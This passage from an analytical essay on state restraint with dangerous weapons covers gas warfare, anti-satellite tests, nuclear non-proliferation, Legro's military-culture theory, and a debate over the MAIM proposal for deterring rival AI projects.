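Scharre and Lamberth recount that the erosion began within weeks of the war's start. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October the Germans fired 3,000 shells filled with an irritant at British troops, who noticed no effect. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, but the cold turned the gas to liquid.

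On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the Allied trenches. The gas killed or injured some 6,000 French troops, and others fled. German infantry were reluctant to follow their own gas and failed to exploit the gap in the Allied line. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles, and it had used cylinders. This was true of Ypres, but Germany had also fired gas shells in the previous months.

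Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September, and the wind blew some of it back over British troops. Both sides soon stopped pretending to observe the declaration and began firing gas shells, 66 million of them by the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

The gas attack at Ypres was easy to detect, because the green cloud was several miles wide, but Britain needed five months to reply in kind. Germany also had reason to think it might never face a reply. No one yet knew how little gas would achieve, and a weapon that broke the stalemate might have ended the war before the enemy could copy it. A government also gains nothing by waiting if it expects its enemy to use the weapon anyway, and German leaders did not trust the other side to hold back. They knew about the French grenades, and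 American newspapers had reported, wrongly, that France had a poison gas shell.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas however an army delivered it, but left states free to make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that the protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. These reservations turned the ban into a promise not to strike first, which is close to the rule that sustains restraint in a repeated game. Stockpiles made the threat of retaliation credible and shortened the time a victim would need to respond. Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other's forces in the Second World War, although fear of retaliation was only part of the reason.

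### Anti-satellite weapons

Lamberth and Scharre cite anti-satellite weapons as a case in which the United States and the Soviet Union held back without a formal agreement. The restraint was partial. The United States kept nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on a Pacific island until 1975, and the Soviet Union tested an interceptor in orbit, with long breaks, from 1968 to 1982. But neither country built a large anti-satellite force or destroyed the other's satellites. Both used satellites to watch for missile launches and check compliance with arms treaties, so both would have lost a great deal if they had attacked each other's satellites.

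In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised that his country would not be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as others also refrained. Two years later an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American satellite. Under the strict rule of the repeated game, this test should have ended the restraint, but the Soviet Union did not resume its own tests. Congress then barred further American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet pause lasted, and the Pentagon dropped the programme in 1988.

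China ended the pause in destructive anti-satellite tests in January 2007, when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites and left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. China relied on satellites much less than the United States did, so it had less to fear from retaliation in kind. The United States shot down a failing satellite of its own in 2008, and India and Russia destroyed satellites in 2019 and 2021.

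In April 2022 the United States promised to conduct no more destructive tests against satellites with missiles fired from the Earth's surface or the air. By late 2023, 37 states had made this promise, but China, Russia and India had not. The promises are voluntary and do not cover jamming, lasers or satellites that manoeuvre close to others. A state can also keep its missiles ready without testing them on a real target. Anyone with good radar can detect a destructive test almost at once, so the absence of China, Russia and India is a bigger problem than verification.

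### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Reciprocity could restrain some uses of AI in the same way. Two states might each refrain from sending AI agents to attack the other's power grid, because the other could retaliate in kind. The victim would notice quickly, though it might need weeks to identify the attacker.

Restraint in developing advanced AI is harder to sustain. A secret project could run in data centres that look like any others, which lengthens the detection lag. And if AI speeds up AI research, a lead might grow until the rival could no longer catch up. A threat to build the same thing later would then not deter anyone, as in the last row of the table.

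In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a different threat with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state fears that a rival's AI project will either give the rival lasting dominance or produce a system that nobody can control, so it watches the project and threatens to sabotage it. It might begin by covertly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each side expects the other to do this, so neither makes a bid for dominance. To keep the standoff stable, they proposed that states agree in advance on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens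 inside them.

Under MAIM, a threatened state tries to stop a rival's project before the advantage becomes permanent, which is different from retaliating in kind with a model of its own. Detection and sabotage together must therefore take less time than the project needs to succeed. They must also succeed very often, because even a small chance of dominance can be tempting when dominance is worth so much. Suppose that dominance would be worth 10 a year to a state, a failed attempt 2 and mutual restraint 3. If rivals stop an attempt with probability *q*, making one is worth 10 − 8*q*, so the threat deters only if *q* is at least seven eighths.

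Supporters say that states will make such threats whether or not anyone recommends them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They see a choice between an improvised standoff and one that governments have made safer by planning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas racers try to slow only their rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a sabotage standoff may be the default, but says it would be stable only if each side could observe and sabotage the other's work well enough.

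Critics doubt both. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress will be harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are serving customers or training a dangerous model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat MAIM as a leading example of arms control for military AI. But they point out that nuclear weapons inspectors can rely on physical measurements, while no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

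Even with perfect information, governments would have to decide when to act. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI improves through many small steps, and no single one is obviously a bid for dominance. A state that strikes early may hit an ordinary commercial project, while one that waits for certainty may act too late. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligent AI, calls the proposal's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. MIRI also questions whether sabotage could prevent a rival's progress. Destroying chips doesn't erase what researchers have learned, and a stolen or hidden copy of a model can run elsewhere.

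False alarms are a serious danger under such a system. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and criminals constantly attack computer networks, so a government could mistake an accident or a crime for sabotage by another state and retaliate. In Morrow's terms, sabotage resembles the mistreatment of prisoners of war more than the use of gas, because many people can cause an incident that looks like state policy.

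Better defences could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. A government would then have to choose between letting its rival go ahead and bombing the territory of a nuclear power. The early nuclear age gives some reason to doubt that it would bomb. Before China's first nuclear test in 1964, American officials discussed attacking its nuclear sites and decided against it, even though China could not have struck back at American cities.

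## States that could have built nuclear weapons and did not

China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and became the fifth nuclear power. Most forecasters expected many more states to follow. Nuclear weapons are the strongest test of whether states can forgo a useful weapon, because their value was clear after Hiroshima, more states were becoming able to build them, and few of those states had another weapon that could serve the same purpose.

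### The forecasts

In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have it in the 1970s. Sixty years later, nine states have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the gap between the warning and the outcome as a puzzle.

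Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy based his forecast on a secret study from McNamara. The study named eight states that might have the bomb by 1973: Australia, China, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa and Sweden. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did. He adds that most classified and academic studies between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable, and that after India's first test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons.

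The forecasters predicted states' capabilities better than their choices. About two dozen countries still have much of the technology needed to build nuclear weapons. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation, although Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb project, was arguably already an exception.

Kennedy also wanted to prevent the danger he described. The United States and the Soviet Union later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which five recognised nuclear powers could keep their weapons and all other members promised not to acquire any. The forecasts may have failed partly because governments believed them and acted on them.

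### How many states gave up?

Maas's count of 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes includes those that states only considered. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), by Liviu Horovitz and Jonas Schneider of the German research institute SWP, counts more than 20 states that have considered the bomb since 1970. The two counts cover different periods, and "considered" can mean anything from writing a staff paper to running a secret laboratory. Governments also hide their programmes. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* notes that scholars are unsure which states had programmes and when these began and ended.

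The apparent rate of restraint depends heavily on the threshold for counting a state. Ten states have built their own nuclear weapons (today's nine and South Africa). By Maas's count, another 21 to 28 stopped short, which is about seven in ten of the total. If only 20 states, including those ten, had gone as far as an organised weapons programme, the share would fall to half. Many of the states in Maas's count never wanted the bomb enough to pass the tests for restraint. The governments that had made a serious start are the most important cases.

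### Protection with conditions

South Korea pursued nuclear weapons after the United States withdrew some of its troops, then backed down under American pressure. The withdrawal, in 1971, removed about 20,000 soldiers, a third of the American force there, and President Park Chung-hee concluded that his country might have to face North Korea alone. His government began secret weapons work and arranged to buy a French plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials threatened to block loans for South Korea's nuclear power stations and to reconsider the whole security relationship. Park cancelled the French plant in early 1976. South Korean interest revived when President Jimmy Carter announced plans, later suspended, to withdraw the remaining ground troops.

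Taiwan began its programme after China's 1964 test. The United States forced Taiwan to stop reprocessing work in the 1970s, but some research continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. By then the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, but Taiwan still needed American arms and reactor fuel.

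Protection and pressure can work together to keep a state from building a bomb. Suppose a bomb would give an exposed state security worth 10, but building it would lose the state its protector and a further 3 through spending and sanctions. If the state thinks its protector would come to its aid with probability *g*, the guarantee is worth 10*g*. The bomb is worth 7 after spending and sanctions, so it is the better choice only if *g* is below 0.7. If the protector can raise the loss from spending and sanctions to 6, the threshold falls to 0.4. Heavy pressure can therefore hold back an ally that has only moderate faith in its guarantee, as in Taiwan. This calculation leaves out the years between starting a programme and finishing it, when the state might have neither a protector nor a bomb.

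In *Stopping the Bomb*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions work mainly as a threat. Governments that depend on the United States expect sanctions and never start a weapons programme, or stop quickly once the threat is explicit. The states that suffer sanctions for years are those that had already decided they could bear them, so the record of imposed sanctions understates how well the threat works. Reviewers in a roundtable from ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, largely accepted this argument and valued the book for showing where to look for the successes that this record leaves out.

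Security guarantees did not always keep states from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France built the bomb as members of NATO, and Charles de Gaulle openly doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris. Both countries had strong scientific establishments, and American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons was less firm when they began. Israel went ahead in the 1960s despite President Kennedy's objections, and by 1969 President Nixon had decided to tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not announce it.

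### Sweden, Argentina and Brazil

Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Its defence researchers began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and by the late 1950s Sweden could probably have built a bomb within several years. The supreme commander wanted the bomb, but the governing Social Democrats were divided and their women's organisation campaigned against it. Prime Minister Tage Erlander avoided a split by allowing research to continue while he put off the decision.

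The delay gave officers time to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and support for it in the armed services weakened. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Sweden is the best case for domestic politics as a cause of restraint, but outside factors also contributed. Swedish officers privately expected Western help in a war with the Soviet Union, and American offers of cheap enriched uranium made Sweden's own route to plutonium less attractive. Without the expected help and the uranium offers, Erlander would have found delay harder to defend.

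Argentina and Brazil were rivals with no protector to restrain them. Under military rule in the 1970s, both worked on uranium enrichment outside international inspection and refused to join the NPT. Neither government is known to have made a final decision to build a bomb, but each worried about what the other might do.

Argentina and Brazil reassured each other in small steps. They agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil about its secret enrichment plant before announcing it to the world. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's sensitive facilities. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

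These events fit the assurance game well, but the stakes were lower than between most nuclear rivals. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, and a government that wrongly trusted its neighbour was unlikely to lose its country.

### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The apartheid government assembled six bombs in secret. It feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, and it expected little help from the West. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in the region. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993.

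The weaker external threat made South Africa's bombs less useful, but it does not explain why the government hurried to destroy them. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and keeping the bombs would have made that harder. He was also about to negotiate with the African National Congress, and many observers suspect that white leaders did not want a black-majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. Because the external threat and the regime changed within a few years of each other, this case alone cannot show which mattered more.

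Ukraine is harder to classify because it gave up nuclear weapons that it possessed but could not use. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, but Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine had built many Soviet missiles and might in time have replaced the controls and made the weapons usable. It would then have had to maintain the warheads with a collapsing economy and despite opposition from both Russia and the United States.

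In return Ukraine received economic help and the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. None promised to send troops if another broke its word. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. SWP reports that some observers now think Ukraine was naive. A working arsenal might have deterred the invasion, but Ukraine did not have one in 1994, and trying to create one might have caused a crisis much earlier. Either way, other governments can see that a state that hands over its weapons cannot quickly get them back, and that the promises it receives in exchange can fail decades later.

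### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself help?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn. Its defenders argue that inspections make cheating riskier and that operators of civilian nuclear plants lobby their governments to comply. Sceptics reply that states join because they do not want the bomb anyway, so the treaty does not change what they do.

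Membership figures cannot settle whether the treaty works, because they can make it look very effective even when it has changed nothing. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 want the bomb and will try to build it whatever they sign. The other 80 all join the treaty, and five of the 20 also join, intending to cheat. Programmes then exist in 5 of the 85 members, or 6 per cent, and in all 15 non-members.

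Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. They first used measurable features of each state and its situation to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. They estimated the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

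The method can only match states on what researchers can measure, and a government that wants nuclear weapons has strong reasons to hide that intention. CSIS's essay on the statistics calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible so far but suggests that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks indicate that an unmeasured factor would have to be very strong to reverse their result.

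Related research gives the sceptics some support. Fuhrmann and Li, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons. States involved in military conflicts or with nuclear resources were less likely to ratify, so states with more reason to want the bomb tend to stay out of these treaties.

Both sides can be partly right, because governments change. A leader who doesn't want the bomb may sign the treaty, and a successor who does must then either expel inspectors, which would alarm other countries, or cheat and risk being caught. Membership also comes with American pressure and limits on nuclear exports, and their effects are hard to separate statistically from the treaty's. The treaty probably reduces proliferation, but the sixfold difference should not be taken as a measure of its effect. It also cannot explain earlier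 decisions, such as Sweden's long delay.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India lost a border war with China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. It asked the nuclear powers for protection but did not get a guarantee it could rely on. It refused to join the NPT, tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974, and openly tested weapons in 1998. Supplier states responded to the 1974 test by tightening controls on nuclear exports, which made later programmes slower and more expensive.

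Pakistan had lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971, and the Indian test made it more determined to build a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led the country for most of the 1970s, said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to have one. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work but resumed it in 1981, because getting Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan mattered more to American officials than stopping the weapons program. Pakistan continued to work on the bomb.

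North Korea is the clearest case of a poor state getting the bomb because it was willing to accept almost any consequences. It joined the NPT in 1985, violated it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It traded little with the West, so sanctions did it less damage, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korean artillery could also hit Seoul, which made an attack on its nuclear sites very dangerous.

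All three felt a serious threat and had no protector they trusted. The United States also had less influence over them than over South Korea or Taiwan, or was less willing to use it. Outside pressure therefore seems to work best on states that have a lot to lose and another way to be safe.

### Doubts among American allies

That explanation implies that allies' restraint should weaken if they lose faith in American protection, and events since 2025 have begun to test this. On 16 August 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a reduction in joint exercises with South Korea and called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" (Sohn and Lee, 2026, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*). Later that month Gallup Korea found that 65 per cent of South Koreans favoured nuclear arms and 30 per cent opposed them. In the same poll, support was 78 per cent among the main conservative party's supporters and 60 per cent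 among those of the governing Democratic Party (Kim, 2026, iNews24). But polls have shown similar majorities for more than a decade, and no government has acted on them.

American opinion suggests that building a bomb would still hurt South Korea politically. In a survey reported in The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026), 71 per cent of Americans opposed a South Korean bomb, while 58 per cent supported South Korean nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The United States now allows South Korea to build such submarines, and to enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for civilian purposes. SWP points out that these activities involve no warhead design but would shorten the time South Korea needed to make a bomb.

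The Japanese government is considering an exception to its 1967 principles, which forbid possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons. The exception would allow American warships carrying nuclear weapons to enter Japanese ports in an extreme emergency, according to The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026). This would loosen a form of restraint to strengthen the American guarantee, which might reduce the demand for a Japanese bomb. However, *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports survey evidence that if either Japan or South Korea acquired the bomb, support for doing the same could rise rapidly in the other.

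European governments are mostly looking for a second protector. In 2026, France began offering partners nuclear consultations, joint exercises and visits by nuclear-capable aircraft, but no control over the weapons. The partners include Britain, Germany, Poland and Sweden. ABC News' *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026) reported that both countries were also in talks about a larger role within NATO. Some politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have asked whether their countries may need options independent of both the United States and France.

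SWP found no evidence that any American ally had decided to build a bomb, or that the European states were making technical preparations. So far the allies have responded to doubt by seeking more protection and, in South Korea's case, by gaining abilities that would speed up a later programme. A secret decision would leave little public evidence at this stage, as Park's did in the early 1970s.

### Followers and leaders in AI

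Many states depend on others for advanced AI much as allies depended on the United States for reactor fuel and protection. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. American and Chinese companies build the strongest models. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states have their own AI firms, but these rely heavily on American-designed chips. Robichaud sees computing power as the likely choke point for AI, much like enriched uranium and plutonium for the bomb.

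A supplier could therefore offer chips and access to its best models on condition that the buyer does not train dangerous systems. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted a different condition. Its AI company G42 agreed to phase out Chinese equipment to keep access to American technology, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. The deal shows that a supplier can influence a rich buyer, though the aim was to exclude China, not to limit what G42 could build.

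Such influence may weaken faster than it did with nuclear materials. Anyone can copy an AI model, unlike plutonium, once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A follower refused by one leader may also be able to turn to the other. A security guarantee removes less of the motive for an ally to build its own AI, because an ally safe from attack still wants AI for its economy and may fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off. Maas notes in a Verfassungsblog essay that past restraint was easier when a technology took years to build and earned nothing before it was finished. Park could cancel his reprocessing plant without closing a profitable industry, but AI developers earn money from each model while they work on the next.

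Even where this mechanism works, it restrains only followers. No state could offer the United States or the Soviet Union protection in return for disarming, or cut off their supply of plutonium. The two countries agreed to keep the bomb from others while building tens of thousands of warheads themselves. The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands to make its chips, but both rely on it for security and are unlikely to use its dependence on them to stop American AI projects. China is trying to make its own chips so that no other country can restrain it by cutting off its supply.

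The leaders in AI may also have less reason to stop on their own. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, observes that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas no similar plateau is visible for AI. The United States and China could still share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from everyone else. To limit their own models, they would need something closer to the mutual inspections between Argentina and Brazil, but those countries had no finished weapons to give up and little fear of war with each other.

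## Military culture and three restricted forms of warfare in the Second World War

Governments usually rely on their armed services to judge what a weapon is worth. Officers have spent their careers learning a particular way to fight and usually think well of the tools they know, so two states in similar positions may value the same weapon differently. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) uses this idea to explain why Britain and Germany kept one of three restrictions on warfare after 1939 and broke the other two.

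The London Protocol of 1936, which both countries had accepted, forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people aboard. When the war began, both governments renewed their promise under the Geneva Protocol not to use gas first. They also agreed not to bomb undefended cities or civilians, though no treaty covered bombing.

The submarine rule collapsed almost at once. By October 1939 German U-boats were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, and Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940. The limits on bombing began to break down in May 1940 and were gone by autumn. Neither country used gas against the other's forces. Differences in what was at stake cannot explain why only the restraint on gas lasted, because the same two enemies were fighting the same war in all three cases. Both governments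 also expected gas to be used and prepared for it, so they had not dismissed it as useless.

### From training to decisions

Organizational culture here means an armed service's shared beliefs about how to fight and with which tools. Its influence starts in peacetime, when a service promotes officers who hold the dominant view and spends its money on equipment and exercises that suit that view. The favoured method improves with practice, which makes it seem the right choice, while neglected methods stay clumsy. When war comes, commanders can offer political leaders only the forces and plans they have prepared.

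Officers also interpret events for those leaders. If a restricted weapon suits their idea of war, they tend to treat a stray enemy attack as deliberate and press for permission to respond. If they dislike the weapon, they tend to accept that the attack was a mistake, keep it out of the newspapers and reassure the other side. Legro's theory therefore predicts that officers will sometimes push for escalation and sometimes prevent it.

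### Submarines

Hitler did not want to repeat the First World War, when unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States in against Germany. U-boat captains sailed with orders to obey the rules, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, repeated the orders by radio on 3 September 1939. That evening Captain Lemp of the U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* northwest of Ireland, killing more than 110 people. Lemp said he took the ship for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro rejects both details and adds that the evening was clear and Lemp had come close enough to see that the ship carried no guns.

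Dönitz had trained his crews to be aggressive and to miss no opportunity, and he had revived the older German doctrine of attacking trade. The crews had trained so little in sparing merchant ships that the navy had to explain the procedure to captains on the eve of war. Hitler and the head of the navy, Erich Raeder, were convinced that no U-boat could have sunk the *Athenia*, but Dönitz, who knew the captains, thought one might well have done it.

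Britain treated the sinking as intentional and took defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the protocol. German submariners then cited those measures to their superiors as a reason to lift the restrictions. On 22 September a naval staff officer suggested tacitly approving attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, as long as captains recorded that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz testified at Nuremberg that the navy never forwarded such an order.

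The Royal Navy, by contrast, gave priority to the battleship. Its officers regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers and trained submarine crews to gather intelligence and occasionally attack warships. The first British submarine attack of the war was also an accident, in which the *Triton* sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*, on 10 September. In December the *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards, surfaced and ordered her to stop for a search, as the law required for merchant ships. A German aircraft then drove the submarine off. According to Legro, the *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed her without warning.

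### Bombing cities

British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and returned a few nights later. On 15 May the British cabinet approved a bombing offensive against targets in Germany. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, did not retaliate in kind for months. Hitler reportedly thought that someone on the British side had acted rashly, or that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had acted on its own.

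The Luftwaffe's officers thought mainly about land war. They gave first priority to destroying enemy air power, second to supporting the army and navy, and last to attacking the enemy's economy or morale. They required their heavy bombers to be able to dive, which suited battlefield targets but made the aircraft worse at long-range bombing. In May 1940 the Luftwaffe was busy helping the army defeat France.

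On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries east of London and bombed the city, causing light damage and few deaths. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and the Luftwaffe sent the crews to the infantry as punishment, whereas the submarine commander Lemp had received hardly any rebuke for sinking the *Athenia*. On 25 August, Prime Minister Winston Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin, starting the exchange of reprisals that ended restraint in bombing.

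Churchill had grounds to suspect that the London raid was a mistake. In July he had asked the RAF to be ready to attack Berlin by 1 September, so he may also have wanted a reason to do it. But his faith in bombing was new. He had doubted that it could break civilian morale after the First World War and again in 1939, and on 7 May 1940 he still opposed unrestricted bombing.

The RAF had taught the opposite for twenty years. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for most of the 1920s, put the moral effect of bombing at twenty times the material effect, and he kept officers who agreed with him. After Churchill took office on 10 May 1940, the air staff pressed him to bomb Germany, and RAF intelligence reported large effects on morale on little evidence. By July, Churchill saw no way to win without a "devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers. The RAF was also the only British service that could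 strike Germany directly, although its aircraft could have done more against the invasion fleet or the U-boats instead.

### Gas

Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British regular officers remembered civilian chemists interfering in the First World War, and they looked down on technical soldiers. The RAF could have delivered gas from the air but did not want it to take money and bomb loads from high explosive. When Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding recommended mustard gas attacks on Germany in a 1942 article, the chiefs of staff made him cut the line. German generals planned to win by fast movement and encirclement, but gas clogged supply lines and slowed their own troops.

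Several incidents gave both sides an excuse to begin gas warfare. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in September 1939, killing some German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German units sent five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but their commanders decided that someone had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb and did not pursue the matter.

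In December 1943 German aircraft raided the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died in the raid, many of them from gas. The Allies censored the news, and when they could not keep the secret they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio a German shell released a cloud of gas from an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German accepted his word.

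Germany kept to this pattern even as it collapsed. In early 1945 the high command used scarce transport to move its gas stocks away from the advancing Allies, so that no accident would give the enemy a pretext. The armed forces also proposed telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused.

### Culture against other explanations

War is a hard test for a theory about beliefs, because the pressure to survive should override them. For that reason, *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 2014, first printed in 1996) examines wartime decisions.

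The obvious rival explanation is strategic advantage. Britain depended on seaborne trade and Germany did not, so Germany had more to gain from sinking merchant ships. Legro answers that the Royal Navy neglected submarines even when planning for war with Japan, an island power that a blockade could have crippled. Germany also had little to gain by breaking the rules on the first day of the war. It had 26 ocean-going U-boats, only a third of which could normally be on patrol, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. This reply is more convincing for the sinking of the *Athenia* than for the later German campaign, which made strategic sense once Britain had refused to make peace.

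Stronger rules did not always last longer. In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) judged a norm's strength by its specificity (how precisely it defines what states may not do), its durability (how long it has lasted and how well it has survived violations) and its concordance (how widely governments endorse it). The submarine rule was strong on all three, since it was precise, dated back to negotiations in 1922, and had been reaffirmed by all the major powers three years before the war. Yet it collapsed first, while the limit on bombing, which had no treaty behind it, lasted months longer.

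For accidents Legro compared culture with three theories:

- Friction, an idea from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion of war. Mistakes should cause escalation where fighting is intense, operations are complex and information is poor.
- The security dilemma is the problem that one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Escalation is likely when striking first brings a large advantage, as with a surprise gas attack.
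- Traditional organization theory holds that all armed services want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so they should escalate with any weapon they have learned to use.

The table gives the outcomes and the predictions Legro assigned to each theory. "Yes" means an accident or escalation.

| Case | Outcome | Friction | Security dilemma | Organization theory | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
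| Britain, *Oxley* | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, *Bremen* | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Germany, *Athenia* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, bombing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, bombing | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Britain, gas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany, gas | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Culture predicts the outcome correctly in all seven cases, organization theory in three, and friction and the security dilemma in two each. The cases are not independent, since they come from two countries and a handful of services in one war, so a perfect score can't be assigned the 1 in 128 chance it would have if each prediction were an independent coin toss. The rivals' scores also mean little. Organization theory, as Legro states it, predicts escalation every time, so its score only counts how often escalation happened. Predicting restraint every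 time would have been right in four cases, more than any of the three rivals.

### How well does the theory hold up?

A cultural theory becomes circular if the only evidence for a service's culture is what the service did. Legro mostly avoids this by relying on doctrine, exercises, budgets and planning papers, many of them from before the war. He still has to decide which beliefs were dominant. The historian Williamson Murray argues that the Luftwaffe emphasised strategic bombing, while Legro considers the officers who favoured it a minority. Most large services contain several schools of thought, and a scholar who knows the outcome may be tempted to pick the one that fits it.

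The Luftwaffe bombed Warsaw in September 1939 and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, the day before the British cabinet approved its own bombing offensive. Historians dispute whether these were lawful attacks on defended cities. From September 1940 the Luftwaffe bombed London for 57 nights in a row. Its culture may explain why it waited until then, but it did not prevent a long campaign against cities once Hitler ordered one.

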